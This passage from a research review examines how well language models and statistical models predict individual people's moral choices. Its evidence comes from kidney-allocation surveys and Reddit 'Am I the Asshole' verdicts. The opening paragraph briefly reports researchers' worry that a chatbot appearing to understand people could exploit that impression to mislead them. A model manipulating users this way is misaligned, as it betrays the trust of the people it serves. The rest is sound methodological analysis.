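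Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people exchange messages with a chatbot for a month and then examine its account of their values in a two-hour interview. Thirteen finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, though this doesn't mean they endorsed the chatbot's account of their own. The model's predictions of participants' answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire agreed only moderately with their actual answers. It tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues worry that a chatbot that seems to understand people could use that impression to mislead them.

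A swap test could measure how much of this approval is specific to the person. If Ruth rated a stranger's summary, or one that described the average participant, almost as highly as her own, her approval would be weak evidence that her own summary describes her. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared only summaries fitted to the same person's choices, so their ratings can't distinguish a good description of one person from one that most people would accept.

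## Structured dilemmas: examples in a prompt against individual models

Few-shot prompting and individual models can be compared directly on the kidney survey, because both can use the three numbers that describe each patient. Dickerson and colleagues ran this comparison on both groups of 132 respondents, those who had to pick a patient and those who could also flip a coin. Every predictor received 20 of a respondent's choices and predicted the other 20. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each predictor got right.

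| Predictor | Must pick: no examples | Must pick: 20 examples | Coin allowed: no examples | Coin allowed: 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
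| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Average of the eight | 58.6 | 58.4 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 | – | 71.1 |
| Neural network | – | 82.4 | – | 76.1 |

When people had to pick a patient, four language models did better with the examples and four did worse, so the average barely changed. Each score comes from 2,640 predictions and has a standard error of about 1 point, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 5.8 points and DeepSeek-V3's loss of 5.6 are too large to be due to chance. When people could also choose a coin flip, six of the eight models improved with the examples, but the average rose by only 1.3 points. The tree and the network, which learned from the same 20 choices, scored far higher than the language models in both groups.

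### How twenty choices narrow down the weights

McElfresh and colleagues drew each patient's age from 25 to 70, drinks from one to five and dependents from zero to two, so a linear model has only three weights to learn. The weights in Ruth's earlier example (−0.05 per year of age, −0.5 per drink, +0.8 per dependent) imply that one dependent offsets 16 years of age and that one extra drink counts against a patient as much as ten more years. A program can estimate these trade-offs from her choices alone. Suppose her visible pairs include these four, with the patients equal in anything not listed.

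| Pair | Ruth's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40, one dependent; age 30, none | The 40-year-old | A dependent is worth more than 10 years |
| Age 55, one dependent; age 35, none | The 35-year-old | A dependent is worth less than 20 years |
| Age 45, two drinks; age 38, three drinks | The 45-year-old | A drink is worth more than 7 years |
| Age 60, one drink; age 36, three drinks | The 36-year-old | A drink is worth less than 12 years |

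In a hidden pair, patient A is 62, with two dependents and two drinks a week, while patient B is 40, with no dependents and three drinks a week. Under any weights that fit the four choices, A's dependents are worth more than 20 years of age and A's lighter drinking more than 7. Together these exceed the 22-year age gap, so all such weights predict that the person will choose A.

The same choices don't settle a pair in which a 50-year-old has one dependent and a 35-year-old has none, because the 15-year age gap lies between the limits. But Ruth is nearly indifferent between these two people, since a dependent is worth 16 years to her. The unsettled pairs tend to be close calls, which are hard for any predictor. Most real pairs in the survey differ in all three features, so each choice limits a combination of the exchange rates.

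Ruth may also make a mistake, and a program that treated that choice as a strict limit on her weights could rule out the true ones. The logit model avoids this by giving each choice a probability. With the weights above, A scores −2.5 and B scores −3.5, so the probability that she picks A is 0.73. If all three weights were tripled, she would prefer the same patient in every pair, but the probability here would be 0.95. The ratios between the weights describe her priorities, and the overall size of the weights describes how consistently she follows them. On random pairs from the survey, a predictor using her exact weights would be right about 75% of the time with the original weights and about 90% with the larger ones.

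### Other kidney surveys

Individual models also did well on two other sets of kidney choices, which Boerstler and colleagues had collected over repeated sessions. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) trained each model on 70% of a person's choices and tested it on the rest. One study had 15 participants and four patient features, including past crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. The other had 40 participants and five features.

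Logistic regression, a form of the logit model, got 90% of held-out choices right in the first study and 89% in the second. A neural network scored 89% and 86%, and a decision tree 83% and 79%. Participants made more choices here than in the survey by McElfresh and colleagues, and about different patients, so these scores aren't comparable with the 82.4%. But they suggest that a plain logit model might have matched the network in that survey. A decision tree is at a disadvantage because it splits on one feature at a time, so it can only approximate a smooth trade-off in steps.

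Cousins and colleagues also addressed the thresholds that people report using. Their model first transforms each feature with a curve h, then adds up the differences:

P(A) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)]),

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the patients' values for feature i, and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the logit model. If Ruth considers only whether a patient has dependents, her curve rises between zero and one dependent and then stays flat. The curve for one feature can also depend on another feature.

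For one participant, the fitted curves suggested that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, that past crimes hardly mattered, and that the years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. This is close to a list of principles, but it came from a trained model rather than a language model's reading of the choices. The curves were only slightly more accurate than ordinary weights, at 78% against 76% for this participant and 90% against 89 to 90% on average. The advantage was larger, 89% against 85%, for simulated people whose rules the researchers had written. With real participants, the curves are mainly useful because they better describe how someone judges.

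### How much of the accuracy is shared opinion

An individual model has to learn even the most common opinions from Ruth's choices alone. McElfresh and colleagues found that people's weights were broadly similar, generally favoring younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents. Much of the network's 82.4% could therefore come from preferences that Ruth shares with other respondents.

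A separate experiment by Dickerson and colleagues gives a rough measure of this. They fitted a tree and a network, apparently to each respondent's first 30 choices, pooled together, and tested them on each person's last 10.

| Group and model | Fitted to one person | Fitted to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick: tree | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Must pick: network | 82.4% | 76.6% |
| Coin allowed: tree | 71.1% | 64.4% |
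| Coin allowed: network | 76.1% | 66.6% |

When people had to pick a patient, the best individual model, a network, beat the best pooled model, a tree, by 4.9 points. The network was 32.4 points better than guessing and the pooled tree 27.6, so shared opinion could account for about 85% of the network's improvement over guessing. The individual tree did no better than the pooled tree. These comparisons are approximate because the two experiments used different test choices and the pooled models had far more training data.

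The results are similar when measured by log loss. In the group that had to pick, McElfresh and colleagues report that their best individual utility models had a median loss of 0.47 on held-out choices, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Models fitted to 100 people together had an average loss of 0.51 to 0.53, which is most of the same improvement over guessing. Allowing for two types of people instead of one barely lowered the loss.

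The person-specific gain was larger when people could flip a coin, at 9.5 points between the best models. A likely reason is that people differ in how readily they flip. Of the 132 respondents in that group, 26 never flipped, and an individual model can learn this habit without learning anything about their priorities. People also seem to flip for different reasons. Some respondents' choices fitted a model in which a person flips when the two patients have similar scores, while others' choices fitted one in which a person flips when both have strong claims.

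The small network also has a weakness that its accuracy doesn't show. A network with the same layer sizes had a median loss of 0.03 on its training choices and 0.49 on held-out ones, so it had largely memorized the training data. With coin flips allowed, its held-out loss was 1.15, slightly worse than the 1.10 of a model that ignored the patients' features. The network can often predict Ruth's choices correctly, but its probabilities would be a poor guide to when it is wrong.

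### Why the examples didn't help

The tree and the network learned only from the 20 choices, so those choices contained enough information to predict much better than the language models did, even if most of it was about shared opinion. The language models could have improved by almost 20 points just by learning from the examples what respondents generally preferred, so they failed at more than personalization.

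The scores are also surprisingly low. If Ruth had the larger set of weights, always picking the younger patient would match about two thirds of her choices. She is invented, so this is only an illustration, but on 14 fixed pairs from an earlier survey, the language models usually favored the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did. Those defaults should have been enough for a similar score with many respondents. The test may have made the models look worse than they were.

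Dickerson and colleagues tried only one prompt format in this experiment. According to their general description of the prompts, each model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so by the last test pair it would have contained 20 of Ruth's choices and 19 of the model's own predictions. If the first predictions followed the model's defaults, they could have weakened the effect of Ruth's examples.

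The prompt also gave alcohol use in drinks per day. McElfresh and colleagues describe this feature as drinks per week in one place and drinks per day in another. The respondents may have seen weekly figures, in which case the language models were judging much heavier drinkers.

Format mattered in other parts of the study. Most models changed some of their preferences when the researchers reordered the 14 fixed pairs, swapped the two patients or removed the earlier conversation. Nearly all of these changes were in pairs where the number of dependents differed. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed a preference, and it also gained the most from the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that generate reasoning before answering, both improved when people had to pick, while the other six lost 1.4 points on average. Two models are too few to show that reasoning was the cause.

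Strong defaults are another possible explanation. In an experiment with eight patient profiles, both DeepSeek models ranked every younger patient above every older one, regardless of drinking or health. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave drinking the same absolute priority. People made more trade-offs, but examples of their judgments can't change a prediction unless they override the model's fixed ranking. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger and newer models, including GPT-5.1, were more decisive about individual moral scenarios, and suggested that models develop firmer moral priors as they get larger. It did not test whether such priors keep a model from following one person's examples.

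Newer models could also start from better defaults. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with the public's choices on the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models came closer to average human priorities. If the same is true for kidneys, a current model would score higher without examples, but this would not show that it uses examples better. All eight models in the kidney test date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would use Ruth's choices.

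Research outside morality suggests that language models have a more general weakness in learning about a user from successive choices. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of inferring what a particular user wants. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) reports that training models to imitate a program that updates its estimates correctly removes much of the problem, and that the skill carries over to new subjects.

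Nobody tested extracted principles in the kidney experiment. A principle such as "one dependent is worth about 15 years of age" would leave the executor with only arithmetic to do. However, the model writing the principle would first have to estimate the exchange rate from the 20 choices, which may be what the eight models failed to do. A fitted logit model could supply the rate instead, and a language model that can run code could fit one itself.

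### Language models trained on choices

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on every respondent's first 30 choices. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% accuracy on the last 10 choices when people had to pick, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when they could flip a coin. The fine-tuned model receives no information about who is choosing, so these scores do not measure individual prediction. It is about as accurate as the pooled tree and network.

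The experiment shows that language models can learn these trade-offs from written descriptions of patients. Fine-tuning raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 56.1% to 72.1%, whereas the same model scored 51.0% with 20 of the respondent's own choices in its prompt. The fine-tuned models remained poor at predicting coin flips. More than 60% of the flips they predicted were on pairs where the respondent had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the respondents' actual flips. A pooled model would likely struggle here if the decision to flip depends largely on the person.

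Fine-tuning can also help a model use one person's earlier choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants. The model predicted each choice after reading the choices the same person had already made. For new participants, its average log loss was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for specialized cognitive models. It also predicted choices well in a moral task outside its training data, while models without fine-tuning did so less consistently.

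This fits the results on stored ratings, where raw examples helped most after researchers had trained a model to use them. But Binz and colleagues did not swap one participant's history for another's, so their results don't show how much of the improvement was specific to each person. Some of it could come from learning how people in general behave in experiments.

### Combining one person's choices with everyone else's

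A hierarchical model learns from Ruth's choices and other people's at the same time. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built one for the Moral Machine. They described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people spared were old, female or doctors, and gave each respondent a weight for every feature. The model assumes that people's weights vary around a group average:

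wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ),

where wᵢ is the list of person i's weights and Σ describes how much weights vary between people and which ones vary together. If people who give more weight to infants also tend to give more weight to pregnant women, a choice about infants is evidence about both.

For a single weight, ignoring these connections, the estimate is approximately

w = (w_own / s² + w_group / t²) / (1 / s² + 1 / t²),

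where w_own is the value that the person's choices suggest, s is the uncertainty in that value, and t is the typical difference between people. Suppose the average weight for a dependent is 0.8 and t is 0.4. If Ruth's first few choices suggest 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.8, the model's estimate is 1.04, close to the average. If further choices still suggest 2.0 but reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, the estimate rises to 1.76. The model treats her as a typical person until it has good evidence that she isn't.

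A Moral Machine session has only 13 dilemmas. Kim and colleagues used eight for training and five for testing, so an individual model had more weights than training choices. They compared the hierarchical model with two pooled models and with separate individual models, using between 4 and 128 respondents. The hierarchical model improved steadily with more respondents, while the individual models did not improve because they can't learn from other people. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over the pooled models to the personal weights and its advantage over the individual models to the group structure. They plot the accuracies without listing them, so the size of the person-specific gain is hard to judge. In the self-driving car study with nine participants, though, individual models had only a small advantage.

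A hierarchical model would suit the kidney data well, because it could learn from other people's choices that people generally prefer younger patients, rather than having to learn this from Ruth's 20 choices. Comparing it with a pooled model of the same form would also show what her choices add more clearly than comparing a network with a tree.

Dilemmas written in prose would first need numerical features, which Wojtowicz and colleagues' named dimensions could provide. A hierarchical version of their method would pull each person's weights toward the group's average rather than toward zero. It would start from common opinion, as a language model does, but could still learn where Ruth differs.

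## Verdicts observed on Reddit: new people and new situations

Survey participants judge cases that a researcher has chosen. On r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum where Russo and colleagues found their dilemmas, people ask whether they were in the wrong in a real dispute, and other users reply with a verdict and usually a reason. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) used this forum to predict each commenter's verdict. Their data contain 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 people on about 21,000 posts, or roughly ten verdicts per post and sixteen per person. About 70% are "not at fault".

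### Five ways to represent a commenter

The models had to predict a person's verdict from the title of a post and some representation of the person. Plepi and colleagues compared five:

- Averaged embeddings: a program averages the embeddings of the person's other comments, each a list of 768 numbers.
- Authorship attribution: a network learns to guess who wrote a comment. The researchers run it on all of a person's comments and count how often it names each author, which describes the person by the authors they write like.
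- Graph attention network: a network links people who commented on the same post and builds each person's representation partly from those of the people they are linked to.
- Author identifier: the model receives only an arbitrary code for the person, and has to learn from training verdicts what that code implies.
- Priming: a few randomly chosen comments by the person, at most 100 words and word fragments in total, come before the title. This looks like few-shot prompting, but the researchers also trained the model on inputs of this kind.

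None of the representations included the person's comment on the post in question, since that would have given the verdict away.

### Three ways to divide the data

The researchers split the verdicts into training and test data in three ways. In the random split, the same people and posts can appear in both. The split by person tests the model only on people absent from the training data, though other people's verdicts on the same posts may be included there. The split by situation tests the model only on new posts, though the people may also appear in the training data. The table shows accuracy in percent, with macro F1 in brackets. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer "at fault" counts as much as "not at fault".

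| Method | Random split | New people | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 86.1 (83.3) | 86.0 (83.2) | 66.5 (56.2) |
| Authorship attribution | 85.5 (82.4) | 85.2 (82.3) | 68.4 (56.1) |
| Graph attention network | 86.0 (83.0) | 85.6 (82.7) | 67.8 (54.4) |
| Author identifier | 85.1 (82.1) | 84.3 (81.1) | 66.7 (55.0) |
| Priming | 83.9 (80.6) | 70.2 (41.2) | 69.6 (52.9) |
| Always "not at fault" | 70 (41) | 70 (41) | 71 (42) |

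(The F1 scores in the last row follow from the share of "not at fault" verdicts. Plepi and colleagues give 50 as the F1 baseline, which is what random guessing in the right proportions would score.)

The best method's score drops by only 0.1 points when all the people in the test are new, but by almost 20 points when the posts are new. On new posts, every method is less accurate than always answering "not at fault".

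### How a model can seem to know a stranger

Suppose ten people judge a post about skipping a sister's wedding, and nine of them, including Ruth, find its author at fault. If the data are split by person and Ruth's verdict is in the test data, most of the others are probably in the training data. The training data then repeat the post's title several times, nearly always with "at fault", and the model learns to give that answer for that title. It predicts Ruth's verdict correctly without using any information about her. This is leakage, because the training data contain the answer to a test question in another form, here as the majority's verdict on the same post.

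The author identifier shows how much accuracy can come from leakage. The model never learned the codes of people absent from the training data, so those codes contain no usable information about them. It was still right about these new people 84.3% of the time. The best representation reached 86.0%, so what it had learned from their comments added at most 1.7 points.

A follow-up with nearly the same data supports this reading. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, represented people by particular kinds of comments, such as those disclosing demographics, attitudes or relationships. In the split by person, accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.6% whichever kind they used.

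The obvious baseline is to predict that every new person will agree with each post's majority verdict, calculated from the training data. Plepi and colleagues don't report it. This baseline would match their best model if about 86% of commenters side with the majority on a typical post.

A stricter test would use verdicts by new people on new situations. Plepi and colleagues rejected this because people and posts form one connected network, so separating both means discarding verdicts. But the loss would be tolerable. If a researcher held out a fifth of the people and a fifth of the posts, about 64% of the verdicts would remain for training, 32% would be discarded, and 4%, or about 8,400, would remain for testing.

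### What remains on new posts

On new posts, all five methods have a higher macro F1 (52.9 to 56.2) than always answering "not at fault" (about 42), which suggests that the models learned something despite their low accuracy. They lose accuracy because they sometimes predict the rarer verdict and are often wrong when they do. Priming has the highest accuracy and the lowest F1 because it comes closest to giving the same answer every time. In the split by person, its scores are identical to those from always answering "not at fault".

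The post's title alone could explain the higher F1, though, since some titles sound worse than others. Henderson and colleagues ran the missing control, a model given none of the person's comments. On new posts, it performed as well as a model given all of them.

| Comments from the person | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| All | 65.9% | 55.9 |
| Five at random | 67.1% | 58.1 |
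| Five most similar to the post | 71.4% | 62.6 |
| Thirty most similar to the post | 68.8% | 59.2 |

Averaging everything a person has written therefore added nothing, but using five well-chosen comments improved accuracy by 4.4 points and F1 by 6.6. If Ruth has commented on other skipped weddings, those comments help, but averaging them with hundreds about roommates and dogs dilutes them. Even so, 71.4% is only about what always answering "not at fault" would score.

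As with few-shot prompting, some of the improvement may not be specific to the person, because a comment on a similar dispute also shows how people usually judge such disputes. The right control would be five similar comments by a stranger, but Henderson and colleagues compared similar comments only with random ones from the same person.

#### Family conflicts

Plepi and colleagues conclude that personal information helps more the closer the relationship is between the people in a dispute. They computed F1 for each new post and averaged the results by type of relationship. The five methods scored 64.5 to 67.9 on family conflicts, 61.2 to 64.6 on conflicts with friends and other close contacts, and 58.6 to 61.6 on conflicts with people such as co-workers and strangers.

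This conclusion also fits the results on family posts, where the models were somewhat more accurate for people with more verdicts in the training data (correlations of 0.18 to 0.25), as expected if they were learning about those people. But the same correlation was 0.14 to 0.19 for distant relationships and close to zero for friends, so it doesn't rise steadily with closeness. There are also no scores by relationship type for a model without personal data. Commenters may simply agree more about family disputes, which would raise every model's score.

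### Language models with a commenter's history

The models in these two studies were small and had to learn the task from the forum's verdicts. A large language model can already judge a family quarrel reasonably well, so the question is how much a commenter's history improves its predictions of that person's verdicts. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, tested GPT-4o on the forum's eight most active commenters, each with about 1,800 to 2,900 verdicts. They also fine-tuned a separate small language model on each person's verdicts, so the study offers a rare comparison between prompting and individually trained models on real disputes.

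The table shows macro F1 averaged over the eight people. A post counts as disputed if its majority verdict had less than 70% support, which was true of about 45% of the test cases.

| Method | All posts | Disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with random comments by strangers | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o with random comments by the person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o with the person's verdicts on five similar posts | 72.9 | 56.5 |
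| GPT-4o with the person's comments on five similar posts | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o with five past cases chosen by conflicting values | 78.1 | 60.6 |
| Individual model (RoBERTa) | 70.5 | 60.0 |

A language model first identified which values clashed in each post and which one the commenter had favored, so that cases could be chosen by their conflicting values. A dispute about a wedding could then be matched with an earlier one about money if both involved a conflict between family duty and independence.

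On all posts, GPT-4o with the person's comments beat the individual model, the reverse of the result for kidney choices. It still reached 72.2 with strangers' comments, so most of its score did not depend on the person. On disputed posts, where common opinion helps less, the individual model beat every prompt except the one based on conflicting values, which was 0.6 points ahead. A language model's advantage on stories may come largely from agreeing with most people.

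Replacing a stranger's random comments with the person's own raised the average by 2.8 points. Most of this came from two people who found the post's author at fault less than 8% of the time. They gained 8.7 points on average, while the other six gained less than 1. GPT-4o seems mainly to have detected that these two were lenient. Cases chosen by conflicting values helped the other six more, and they gained about 5 points over strangers' comments. But this comparison also lacks a control that uses a stranger's comments on similarly relevant posts.

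An earlier study, *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2022), used older models to predict the verdicts of 30 active commenters. Macro F1 rose slightly, from 59.7 when the model was given the situation and general moral rules about it to 61.1 when it was also given the person's past comments.

The most recent test, in Wu's *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026), compares a written description of a person with their raw history. It covers one verdict from each of 100 commenters, half of whom had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model wrote a persona from each person's other posts and comments and revised it when its predictions were wrong. The persona also included two verbatim quotations, so the predictions didn't rely on the description alone. They were right for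 61 people with the persona, 58 with no personal data and 56 with the person's recent history in the prompt. With 100 people, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so these results can't establish a ranking of the three methods.

### Posts the models may have read

In both of these newer studies, the prompt left out the person's comment on the test post. The language model may still have been trained on the post and the comment, a problem called contamination. The data in Lee and Goldwasser (2025) run from November 2014 to June 2023 and were all public before OpenAI released GPT-4o. Wu also used historical posts from an existing dataset.

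Contamination could make the gain from personal data look smaller or larger than it is. A model that has memorized how most commenters judged a post will score higher even without personal data, which shrinks the apparent gain. The gain is inflated if Ruth's other comments help the model reproduce what she wrote about that post.

Russo and colleagues asked a model three times whether each of their neutral retellings came from this forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognized. This removes the forum's style, but a model that doesn't recognize the source might still have learned the usual verdict on that dispute.

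Models also differ in how much they remember. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) used a quiz that asks a model to pick out an original online text from copies with a few words changed. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had memorized 57 to 62% of the texts, two Llama models 11 to 17%, and Qwen3-32B none. The texts contained queer slang rather than moral verdicts, but researchers could run the same quiz on forum comments before choosing a model.

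A cleaner solution is to test models on posts written after their training ended. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand online discussions, compared threads from 2008 to 2018 with threads from early 2026. Models were not systematically more accurate on the old threads. This is mildly reassuring, but the old and new threads came from different websites, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden any advantage from having seen the old ones in training. To test predictions of Ruth's moral verdicts, researchers could use her history from any period as long as the test posts are recent.

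### Judging in public

Unlike surveys, the forum provides disputes that mattered to someone, described in that person's own words, and thousands of people willing to judge them. But commenters choose which posts to judge. Ruth may comment only when a post makes her angry, or when she expects others to agree with her. A model that predicts those verdicts well might do much worse on cases somebody else picks for her. Henderson and colleagues also suggest that the surplus of "not at fault" verdicts could arise because people dislike using the harsher label, or because posters describe themselves favorably. Neither tendency would reveal much about Ruth's principles.

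Researchers know the commenters only through what they write. Plepi and colleagues could identify an age for about 16% of them and a gender for about 42%. The data also don't show whether someone would judge the same post the same way twice, so there is no estimate of the best score a predictor could reach.

Commenters can also read earlier replies before writing their own. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker influence in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the forum, showed some of them what percentage of Reddit users agreed, and asked again. People who saw no percentages changed their verdict or became less confident 5.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% for those who saw them. The rate was 27.3% for people who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority.

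Seeing other people's opinions therefore puts more pressure on dissenters, and verdicts on the forum may agree with the majority more than the same people's private judgments do. That would make the verdicts easier to predict without personal data and hide some of the differences that a personal model should find. The experiment avoided this problem by recording each person's first verdict before showing any percentages. It covered only two dilemmas per person, too few to learn anyone's principles, but a longer version could collect independent verdicts on real disputes.
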